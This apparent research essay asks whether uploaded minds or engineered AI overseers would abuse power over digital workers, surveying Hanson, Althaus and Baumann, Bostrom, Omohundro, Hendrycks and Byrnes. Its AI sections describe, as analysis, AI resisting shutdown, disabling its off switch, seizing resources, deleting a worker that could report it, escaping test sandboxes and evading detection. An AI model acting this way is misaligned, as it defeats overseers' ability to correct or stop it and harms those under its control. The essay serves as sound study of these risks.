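The character of the first volunteers may matter less than which of them are copied most. Hanson's Extropy article gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her money to make a copy, which would pay for its own computer and body out of its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Because each copy already knows the job and can start at once, more are made until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then many other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one upload. Hanson thought that if scanning were expensive or computers were cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. In his later book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up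 of all the copies of one person.

This process would select for motives as well as skills. The uploads that spread would be capable people who were willing to work for very little and valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

Such people seem unlikely to abuse power. Hanson expects ems to be more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than people today. Most would also have a subjective age of 50 or more, and he expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes. The economist Bryan Caplan thought employers would select even more strongly for docility. On the website Econlib (2016), he asked why they wouldn't simply copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In another Econlib (2016)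 post a month later, he predicted that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves, because humans would at first control which brains to copy and feel little sympathy for anything they don't see as human.

If Caplan is right, selection would mostly produce uploads that put up with abuse, and the main risk of abuse would come from their owners. But some uploads would manage others, and that job might favor different traits. Hanson expects uploads to act like people who get and keep power today, for instance by flattering their bosses and asking directly for what they want. He also expects competition to encourage more punishment at work. An employer choosing a manager to copy might look closely at the manager's output and hardly at all at how the manager achieved it.

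Copying could change how common dark traits are among uploads without changing anyone's character. Suppose that 100 people become uploads and that one of them has strong dark traits, such as callousness and a taste for domination. An employer finds that this upload gets results, so it runs 100 copies of it and one copy of each of the other 99. Of the resulting 199 minds, 100 have strong dark traits, which raises the share from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the employer instead ran 100 copies of each of the other 99 and only one of the upload with dark traits, the share would fall to about one in 10,000.

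A limit on copying would reduce the danger. If the employer in the example could run at most five copies of anyone, the dark upload would supply 5 of 104 minds, or just under 5 per cent. But a limit would be hard to enforce. Hanson warned that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even under a world government, people might copy uploads in secret. He preferred to tax copies. Shulman adds that an economy of uploads might double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed unrestricted copying could soon overpower one that did not.

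Enforcement would also require close surveillance, which would give somebody else a lot of power. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made of copies from rival groups, in which each member could alert the outside world independently. This would restore some of the accountability that copying removes, because no single mind would control the inspectors.

Hanson's economy may never exist. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived. AI has advanced much faster than he assumed, so there may be little demand for uploaded workers by the time anyone can make them. The most-copied uploads might then come from people who wanted to copy themselves and could afford to, and nobody knows what such people would be like.

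### A few dangerous people, or nearly everyone?

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that a small number of people are unusually dangerous. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). In their view, Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits to a high degree. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that a leader's personality matters too.

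Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than personalities, and that historians may notice malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. They worry mainly about what a malevolent leader could do with better technology. Past dictators grew old and died, but an uploaded one might rule indefinitely, with nobody left to restrain any sadistic tendencies.

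*What is malevolence?*, a later review of how to define and measure these traits, collects estimates of how common they are.

| Measure | People studied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | 11,497 adults, mostly in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, on a checklist that stresses criminal behaviour | General adult population | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | Managers, executives and some other professionals | 12.9% |
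| Narcissistic personality disorder | Pooled studies | 1.9% |
| Answers at least as dark as "agree" on every item of a general dark-trait scale | Over 2 million visitors to a website | About 3% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two | The same survey | 21.1% |
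| Disagree that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | The same survey | 11.8% |

The estimates for psychopathy vary so much partly because the traits are matters of degree and each test uses a different cutoff. Even the 4.5 per cent estimate has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 7.9 per cent. Most of the figures rely on self-reports, so they are probably too low, although some people answer questionnaires as a joke. The website's visitors also chose to take a test of their dark side, so they may not be typical.

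Even the lower figures matter if most copies come from the first few dozen uploads. If 3 per cent of people are dangerous, a random group of 36 has about a two in three chance of including at least one of them. At 1.2 per cent, the chance is about one in three.

Nearly 17 per cent is far too many people to be a sadistic fringe. The statement they agreed with mentions "some people", and many of them may have been thinking of someone who had wronged them, in which case their answers reflect vengefulness rather than a wish to hurt just anyone. *What is malevolence?* defines its subject as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. That covers both cruelty and callousness, so an overall malevolence score is a poor guide to whether an upload would be cruel or callous.

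Others think that differences between individuals hardly matter once one group has enough power over another. English landowners enclosed common land that poorer villagers depended on, and much of the country's elite took part. Very large numbers of people helped colonial rule last for centuries, and the decent ones among them did not stop it. Few of these people had to be sadists, because they benefited from the arrangement and many of them seldom saw its victims.

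Those who stress personality reply that some rulers were much worse than others. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession, soldiers cut off workers' hands to enforce rubber quotas. International outcry led Belgium to take the territory from him in 1908. But a ruler's personality doesn't explain all of the harm, because tens of millions of people died in famines in British India under officials who mostly had no wish to see them starve.

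The two sides are partly explaining different harms. Exploitation and callousness require only self-interest and some distance from the victims, so almost any group of uploads with unchecked control might become exploitative or callous. Deliberate torture probably depends more on a few individuals, or on ordinary people who feel wronged. But people tend to copy what others get away with, so if one overseer torments its workers and nobody objects, milder overseers may start to do the same. Keeping the worst candidates out could therefore prevent a disproportionate amount of harm, but the remaining uploads would still need supervision.

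### Screening the candidates

Althaus and Baumann think it would be crucial to screen people for malevolence before uploading them, especially the first few. But clever, self-controlled people can easily lie on a questionnaire or charm an interviewer. *Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the subject, adds that existing tests pick out the most visibly harmful people, who may not be the ones who do the most harm. For example, many psychopathy tests count impulsiveness toward the score, but a psychopath who can wait may do more damage in the long run.

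Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues, running thorough background checks and, eventually, measuring brain responses to other people's pain. None of these is reliable yet, since friends can be mistaken or bribed and brain tests would need much more research. Testing for kindness instead is no easier. Skvarc et al. (2026) note that psychologists know much less about benevolent traits than about malevolent ones, which have a well-established link with aggression.

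Even an imperfect test could help. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the others. It would reject 27 dangerous candidates and 97 harmless ones, leaving 876 people, of whom only 3 are dangerous. Losing the 97 would hardly matter to a project that wanted only a few dozen uploads. But the 3 dangerous people who passed would probably be the best liars, and one of them might be copied a million times.

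The 97 might disagree, since the organisers would have turned them away for a trait they did not have. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that even accurate tests might discriminate unfairly by judging people on innate characteristics rather than their actions. They also warn that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, and raise the possibility that rulers might use genetic selection to breed out rebelliousness by calling it antisocial. Whoever chose the first uploads could screen out rebelliousness too, which might produce uploads that never abused anyone on their own initiative but would do so when told to.

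### Testing a copy

Testers could also put a copy of an upload in complete control of a simulated prisoner, a test that is impossible with humans. Shulman proposes examining copies through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, describes testing an upload repeatedly from the same starting point.

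Testers would learn much more by restarting the upload between trials than by running a single trial. They could give the same copy an obedient captive, then an insolent one, then one that begged for mercy, and it would remember none of the others. By also varying whether the work required inflicting pain, they could distinguish cruelty from callousness and from anger provoked by a threat far better than they could with any questionnaire.

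One weakness is that the copy might suspect a test. Hanson expects uploads to agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. Uploads in unusual situations would then wonder whether they were in a simulation, and he thinks this would make them especially loyal and reliable. Their suspicion would help deter abuse, but it would weaken the test, because good behaviour by an upload that thinks it may be watched is poor evidence of what it would do in private. A month's trial also would not show how the upload might change after decades in charge.

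There is also a serious moral objection. If uploads are conscious, the copy under test is a person, and the testers deceive and provoke it, perhaps thousands of times, and then delete it. The original may have agreed to this, but the copy may want to go on living. The captive is an even harder problem. Hanson thinks intelligent artificial characters would usually cost too much to run in ems' virtual worlds, so a convincing captive might have to be another upload, which would suffer if the candidate were cruel. Using a volunteer actor whom the testers could pull out at once would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing altogether.

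The testers would also have complete control over the upload, which could not leave and which they could restart at will. This is the same power they would be trying to keep from anyone likely to abuse it, so someone outside the project would have to monitor the testers too.

### Editing out sympathy

A person with a bad temper can try to control it, but an upload might be able to change the software that produces it. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of small changes would work, because nobody would yet understand brains well enough to redesign them. Shulman expects that most attempts to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. But someone willing to test edits on many copies and delete the failures might find a few changes that made an upload more productive. Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman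 fast".

An upload might or might not gain by deleting its empathy. It might work longer hours or bargain harder if other people's distress no longer troubled it. But empathy helps people understand one another, so removing it might make an upload worse at its job. However, people can understand others without caring much about them, as Van Kleef's powerful listeners did, and Althaus and Baumann note that some psychopaths read people extremely well. An upload might therefore be able to delete its concern for others and still understand them.

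Damage to its reputation could outweigh what an upload gains by abusing power. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse an upload if any other copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted on a loan. Employers and partners could likewise refuse to deal with every copy of a person if one had been cruel. This would protect workers only when somebody could see how they were treated, so it would not protect the worker in the archive.

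A person who cares about others has a good reason to keep caring, because they can foresee that they might otherwise hurt people who matter to them now. They are more at risk of losing that concern if the change comes in small steps. An uploaded supervisor might turn down her distress for one difficult week, much as surgeons learn to put theirs aside. She would then be a little less reluctant to turn it down further. Competition could also push her to make such changes. Shulman argues that if a risky change made uploads more productive, those who refused it might no longer earn enough to pay for their own hardware.

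Some uploads might choose to strengthen their sympathy instead. *What is malevolence?* cites research in which even people relatively high in dark traits rated those traits as more unlikeable than likeable. Other studies have found that some people don't want to change such traits, and that some even endorse them. A man who regretted his temper might gladly have it reduced, while a sadist proud of his cruelty would probably refuse. More sympathy would not always make an upload safer, since someone who feels more for their friends may be harsher towards their friends' enemies.

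A decent person about to take charge of others could save a copy of themselves on the first day, to be restored if they became cruel. This might work if power corrupts people slowly. If power mainly reveals faults they already had, the copy would have the same faults and would show them again. Someone else would also have to decide whether to restore the copy, because a person who had come to enjoy power would be unlikely to give it up.

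## Would an AI that never evolved want to dominate anyone?

An upload would start out with human motives, even if it later edited them. An engineered AI may have none of them, because it is not a copy of a brain and did not evolve by competing for food or mates. Several well-known scientists have concluded that such an AI would not want to dominate anyone. Others reply that it might seek power, either because power helps with almost any goal or because competition between AI systems would favour those that sought it.

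### Intelligence and ambition

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against the fear of an AI takeover. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which the ability itself doesn't supply. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals win status and reproduce, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. An AI that never went through natural selection had no need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

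Zador and LeCun supported this by comparing animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are also among the most intelligent animals, but they mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. If intelligence itself produced a wish to dominate, males and females of the same species should not differ so much. Zador and LeCun linked the difference to testosterone. Human aggression has little to do with testosterone levels, so this explanation is doubtful for humans, but the comparison holds whatever the cause.

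The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument a year earlier. In *We're told to fear robots*, a book extract published in Popular Science, he wrote that the fear of a robot takeover confuses thinking with wanting. He argued that human brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because they evolved through competition. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so generous that they barbecue themselves for people to eat. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker wrote that stories of AI tyranny "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

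Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about AI, but he agrees that it would not inherit this vice. A day after publishing his evolutionary account of why power corrupts people, he applied it to AI in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He wrote that the tendency to be corrupted by power would no more appear in a Friendly AI's code than its transistors would start to bleed. "Friendly AI" was his term for a system whose designers had succeeded in giving it good goals.

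Humans run on what Yudkowsky called "corrupted hardware". They are biased toward believing that everyone would benefit if they took power. Even a sincere belief of this kind is poor evidence, so they need rules such as never cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. An AI without this bias could rely on its own estimates. Yudkowsky accepted that it might then be right to kill one person to save five, if it had no better option. An incorruptible AI would not always be gentle, and people would need to be very sure that its designers had removed the bias before letting it ignore rules that people apply to themselves.

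### Power as a means

Like Pinker, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates intelligence from goals, but he reaches a more worrying conclusion. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. But Bostrom also defends an instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several of these aims amount to having power.

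The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made the case in a 2008 talk about a robot that only wants to play chess. With one step added from Bostrom, the argument runs as follows:

1. The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to lead to the most chess.
2. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
3. If someone gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
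4. Energy, materials and computers would help it to play more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.
5. People may try to prevent all this, so it has a reason to gain control over them or get rid of them.

Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the second step more briefly: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

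None of this requires the robot to feel anything. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that tugs at the agent. Most people who file a tax return do it to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file one. An AI could likewise seek power as a means to something else, without feeling any urge for it.

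The strength of this reason depends on how many games the robot would expect to lose by disabling the switch or leaving it alone. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will turn it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it loses 20 games on average. If disabling the switch takes only as long as five games, the robot does better by disabling it. But if there were also a 10 per cent chance that its owners would notice the attempt and scrap it, the robot would lose about 100 games on average by trying, so it would leave the switch alone. Its good behaviour would then depend on supervision, as the good behaviour of many powerful people seems to.

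Even an AI with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that only has to make 32 paper clips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an AI with no other goal would have no reason to stop.

### Doubts about the chess robot

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, objects that the argument assumes human-like goals, which persist from one situation to the next. A real chess program "wants" to win only in a very limited sense, and it doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry proposes giving AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that people can change at any time. He also proposes reducing a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

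This narrows the argument to systems that plan ahead and pursue a result regardless of who is in charge. But a chess program has no information about being switched off, so its lack of resistance is little evidence of how a system with that information would behave. Developers also train language models instead of writing goals into them, so it is hard to know whether a model has adopted such a clause. Even if the clause worked, it would protect only the people with authority to switch the system off. An AI overseer that accepted shutdown by its owners could still treat the workers under it as obstacles.

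Quanta Magazine put the argument to several scientists in its April 2026 article *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, defended it, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like this, since someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks self-preservation can't be a subgoal. In his view, only something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps itself going, could really care about surviving.

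Di Paolo may be right about caring, but the chess robot only has to predict that it can't play while it is off. Mitchell's example shows that people don't normally go to extremes to pursue a goal, but people have many other goals and would meet fierce resistance if they tried to take everything. An AI might have one overriding aim and face nobody able to stop it.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis more formally in *Instrumental Convergence?*, using decision theory to work out what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would lean towards choices that left less to chance, preserved their desires and gave them more options later. He did not find the same general bias towards everything on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results gave at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. But even these limited tendencies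 would incline an overseer to keep control, because a worker that can refuse or leave makes the future less certain.

### Indifference to the worker

Omohundro observed that an AI seeking resources would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt. By this argument, if the overseer of the digital archive wanted only a sorted archive, it would be callous and exploit others.

By this argument, the overseer would be indifferent to the worker's pain rather than enjoy it. If the most efficient way to run the worker left it in constant distress, the overseer would run it that way for a thousand years, but it would switch at once if a painless method became slightly more efficient. It would not enjoy being in charge either, and would give up its command without regret once a simple program could sort the archive better, although it might delete the worker to free the hardware.

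The orthogonality thesis allows for a cruel AI. If almost any final goal can go with intelligence, an AI could have the goal of making others suffer. But somebody would have to choose that goal, or training would have to produce it, whereas a very wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to seek control.

Yudkowsky can accept this argument and still say that power would not corrupt a Friendly AI. Corruption is a change in what someone wants once they have power, and an AI without the human circuits would keep the goals it had before. It would use its power well if those goals were good. An AI whose goals left out people's welfare would already be dangerous when it was weak, and power would only give it the means to act on those goals.

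In 2008 Yudkowsky was describing an AI that its designers had got right. His later work is mostly about the danger that designers will get it wrong. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means artificial superintelligence. Soares confirmed in an interview with Mounk that they meant the title literally. The deaths they predict don't require anyone to hate humans or enjoy ruling them.

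### LeCun's guardrails

Hinton now thinks AI needs the "maternal instincts" that evolution gave to parents, as a counterweight to its goal of getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for several years, which was to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, within guardrails. The two essential guardrails were submission to humans and empathy (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*). Many simpler ones would cover everyday dangers, such as swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

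LeCun compared these guardrails to the instincts of animals and humans. His emphasis had changed since the 2019 article, in which the main reassurance was that AI lacked certain instincts. If an AI needs built-in submission and empathy to be safe, lacking a dominance drive is not enough. Omohundro had made a similar point when he said the AI drives he described would be present unless explicitly counteracted. Submission to humans would not protect a digital worker, which would have to rely on the AI's empathy.

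LeCun has not become more worried about a takeover. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, some of them smarter than the scientists they assist, and that "we will still be their boss". In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). By then AI agents had broken out of their test environments in several incidents. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated systems that are supposed to contain agents during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

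A gap in containment explains how an agent got out, but it doesn't explain why. The agent may have left simply to finish its task, without any ambition. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve. The incidents therefore fit the instrumental argument at least as well as they fit LeCun's, and they aren't evidence of a wish to dominate.

Later that month LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction because today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Neither argument relies on the claim about evolution. A lack of ability protects people only until AI improves, and LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence in every field eventually.

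### Competition between AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI already meets the conditions for natural selection, which Zador and LeCun assumed it would not go through. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions, none of which requires genes or living things. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones and imitate their competitors' successes, and customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

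Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes make more money. Other companies copy it. They also supervise it less as months pass without a visible mistake, because supervision is expensive.

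Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again, but they do it without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, describes AI managers that ruthlessly lay off thousands of workers and may not believe they have done anything wrong.

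A small advantage can be enough for unscrupulous AIs to become the majority. Suppose 1 per cent of AI managers were unscrupulous, and in each round of replacement companies made 10 per cent more copies of each of them than of each other manager. Unscrupulous managers would make up just over half of the total after 50 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100. Human generations take decades, but Hendrycks points out that software could go through many generations in minutes.

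The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. AI development looks more like domestication, since people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, whereas selfishness in nature builds up through many small inherited changes.

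Competition does not necessarily make a technology more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers prefer safe airlines and regulators enforce standards. Similar pressure could also work on the AI managers in the example. If companies caught and scrapped more than about 9 per cent of the unscrupulous managers in each round, the losses would outweigh their advantage in copying, and their share would shrink. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often people will detect bad conduct and whether they will act on it. A system that understands how people choose might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that was already selfish would want to do so, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

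Domestication protects only those the breeder wants to protect. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs and that armies may choose the most lethal AI. Passengers made flying safer because their own lives were at risk. A digital worker doesn't buy the AI that oversees it, and a customer who wants an archive sorted may never learn how the overseer treats the worker. Careful selection by customers could therefore produce overseers that are honest and obliging towards people but merciless towards other digital minds.

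Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would resemble domestic animals that had gone feral. Blind selection could then produce systems that strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry suggests that governments should probably ban self-replicating AI for this reason. He and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would still not be blind.

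Feral competition could give AI systems a real dominance drive, meaning that they would value control for itself. The chess robot in the instrumental argument wants control only for the sake of chess. But evolution often makes useful things attractive in themselves, as it did with sugar and perhaps with power over others, and it might do the same with control in systems that had competed for thousands of generations. These systems would become cruel only if wanting others to suffer also helped them spread.

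### Punishing without anger

An AI can respond to threats without feeling fear. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. If the archive worker could alert someone who would shut the overseer down, the overseer might calmly delete the worker to prevent that.

The overseer might also punish the worker to prevent further refusals. This is rational when punishing uses fewer resources than the prevented refusals would have wasted. Suppose each refusal wastes ten hours of the overseer's work, and punishing takes one hour and cuts the chance of another refusal from 50 to 20 per cent. Punishing then saves three hours on average, a net gain of two. Punishment would waste time if restoring an earlier copy of the worker was quicker. It would achieve nothing if the worker couldn't do the task, or if the overseer was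 about to delete the worker and no other worker would hear about the punishment.

How severe a punishment must be to deter refusals depends on how often the overseer notices them. A worker that weighs the consequences will refuse if it gains more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the overseer catches one refusal in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the worker's gain. If it catches every refusal, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. An overseer acting on cold calculation may therefore have reason to punish savagely when supervision is poor, but it has little reason to punish more than mildly when it can see everything.

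A threat response begins with a perceived danger or insult and can continue after the danger has passed, as it does in mice. Reassurance can calm a person who feels threatened, but it would not affect an overseer that punishes only to deter. Such an overseer would stop if it learned that the worker could never refuse again, whereas an angry one might still want to finish the punishment.

The distinction becomes less clear when an agent has to make its threats believable. Punishing a worker that has already refused uses resources and can't undo the refusal. If the overseer will never deal with that worker or any witness again, it has no reason to carry out its threat, and a worker that understands this can ignore the threat. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with suggesting that an agent could solve this problem by changing its own goals to value retribution for its own sake, even to its own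 detriment, and then letting others see the change. Bostrom describes a milder version in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others verify that it has.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that human emotions such as anger serve the same purpose, since people are less likely to cheat someone they know will retaliate whatever the consequences. An AI that took Shulman's route would, through calculation, end up with something close to vengefulness. It would want to harm those who had wronged it, even if nobody else would ever find out.

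An overseer with complete control over its worker has little need to make itself vengeful, because it can edit the worker instead of threatening it. Becoming vengeful makes more sense between rivals of similar strength that can't rewrite each other. But an AI that had made itself vengeful to deter its rivals might later take charge of a worker. Unless it had limited its new goal to rivals, it could treat the worker's first refusal as a wrong to avenge.

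## What if an AI were built with human-like social drives?

An AI that wanted power only as a means to other goals would have no reason to be cruel or to spare anyone. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain in the hope of making AI safer, proposes giving "brain-like" AI some of the inborn drives that lead people to care about one another. Such an AI would learn and plan by methods similar to the brain's. Nobody has publicly shown how to build these drives into one. The drives behind human compassion may also be closely tied to those behind spite, so the proposal could make a powerful AI cruel instead of callous.

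### The comparison with psychopathy

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from early 2026, Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He reasons that to run a company for years or found a new science, an AI has to find the few useful actions among an enormous number of useless ones. He sees only two ways to do this. An AI can imitate skilled people, as he thinks language models mostly do, or it can want some outcome and search for actions that bring it about.

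An AI that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skill, but an AI that plans towards outcomes does not. If programmers reward the planning AI for making someone happy, it may drug that person. If they punish it for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. People also plan towards outcomes, but Byrnes thinks the social instincts they evolved keep most of them from being ruthless.

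One reader objected that developers increasingly train language models with rewards, and that a model might start by imitating people and keep human-like goals as it became more capable. Byrnes replied that if such a model kept learning for long enough, the influence of its original human training text would fade. Both are forecasts about systems that learn for much longer than today's do.

In a 2018 study of psychopathy, Lindsay Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. Most people take longer to count the dots they can see if the figure can see a different number, which suggests they notice its point of view automatically. Prisoners who scored higher on a psychopathy checklist slowed down less, though they could still report what the figure saw when asked. An AI without social drives might similarly work out what people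 felt only when it had a use for the information.

The comparison is also misleading because people with psychopathy still have many ordinary human motives. They get bored and look for thrills, and some enjoy controlling others. Byrnes suspects that a strong wish for dominance can exist alongside very weak sympathy. An AI with no social drives would lack both the wish and the sympathy, so it could be as callous as a psychopath without enjoying anyone's humiliation.

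### How another person's feelings become a reward

Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning system, which includes the cortex, from its steering system, which genes specify and which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system issues rewards, which are signals that make the learning system favour or avoid the thoughts and actions that just preceded them. Eating when hungry brings a positive reward, and pain brings a negative one.

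Social drives are harder to explain. A child has to learn what "my sister is upset" means, and in the cortex the idea is just one pattern of activity among countless others. Genes can't label that pattern in advance, so the steering system needs some other way to tell that it calls for sympathy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes roughly the following steps:

1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal in the steering system that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of one's own species.
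2. The learning system discovers which thoughts usually go with this signal, so thinking about an absent person can switch it on too. In the same way, people can get jittery when they hear that there is a spider behind them.
3. The brain also learns from its own experience which thoughts go with pleasure and which with displeasure.
4. When someone notices another person, their attention leaves their own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. If the brain registers displeasure at that moment, the steering system treats it as the other person's.

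The "compassion / spite circuit", as Byrnes calls it, then turns this reading into a reward. The reward depends on a setting that ranges from friend to enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while the reverse is true for an enemy. The reaction is stronger when the stakes of the encounter are higher. For example, Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings.

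He presents the circuit as a diagram, but a simple multiplication captures the main idea:

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × other person's apparent feeling × stakes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's pain counts as −5 and the stakes as 1. The reward is −5 if that person is a friend, set to +1, and +5 if they are an enemy, set to −1. If the stakes fall to 0.1, the rewards shrink to −0.5 and +0.5. One circuit could therefore produce compassion, spite or near-indifference to the same pain.

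### Four rewards from one circuit

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you. The second distinction matters because the circuit responds strongly to eye contact and being spoken to, and at those moments the other person's feelings are often about you.

| Reward | The other person seems to be | Are they thinking about you? | Everyday example |
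|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend | No | You are relieved when a friend finds her lost dog |
| Approval | A friend | Yes | A colleague you admire praises your work, and you feel good all afternoon |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy | No | You are pleased when a neighbour you hate gets a parking ticket |
| Provocation | An enemy | Yes | You insult a rival and enjoy watching him get angry with you |

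Sympathy alone would be a poor guide for a powerful AI. Byrnes suggests that an AI with no other motive might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin because the drug would make them feel wonderful. In people, the desire for approval discourages this kind of plan. People can feel approval just by imagining what someone they admire would think, and Byrnes believes their pride in being honest or respecting others' wishes comes from this.

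### When the worker refuses

Suppose the overseer of the digital archive has all four rewards and regards its worker as a friend. When the worker refuses to continue, the overseer finds the worker's distress unpleasant and also wants to keep the worker's good opinion, so it has two reasons to ask what is wrong.

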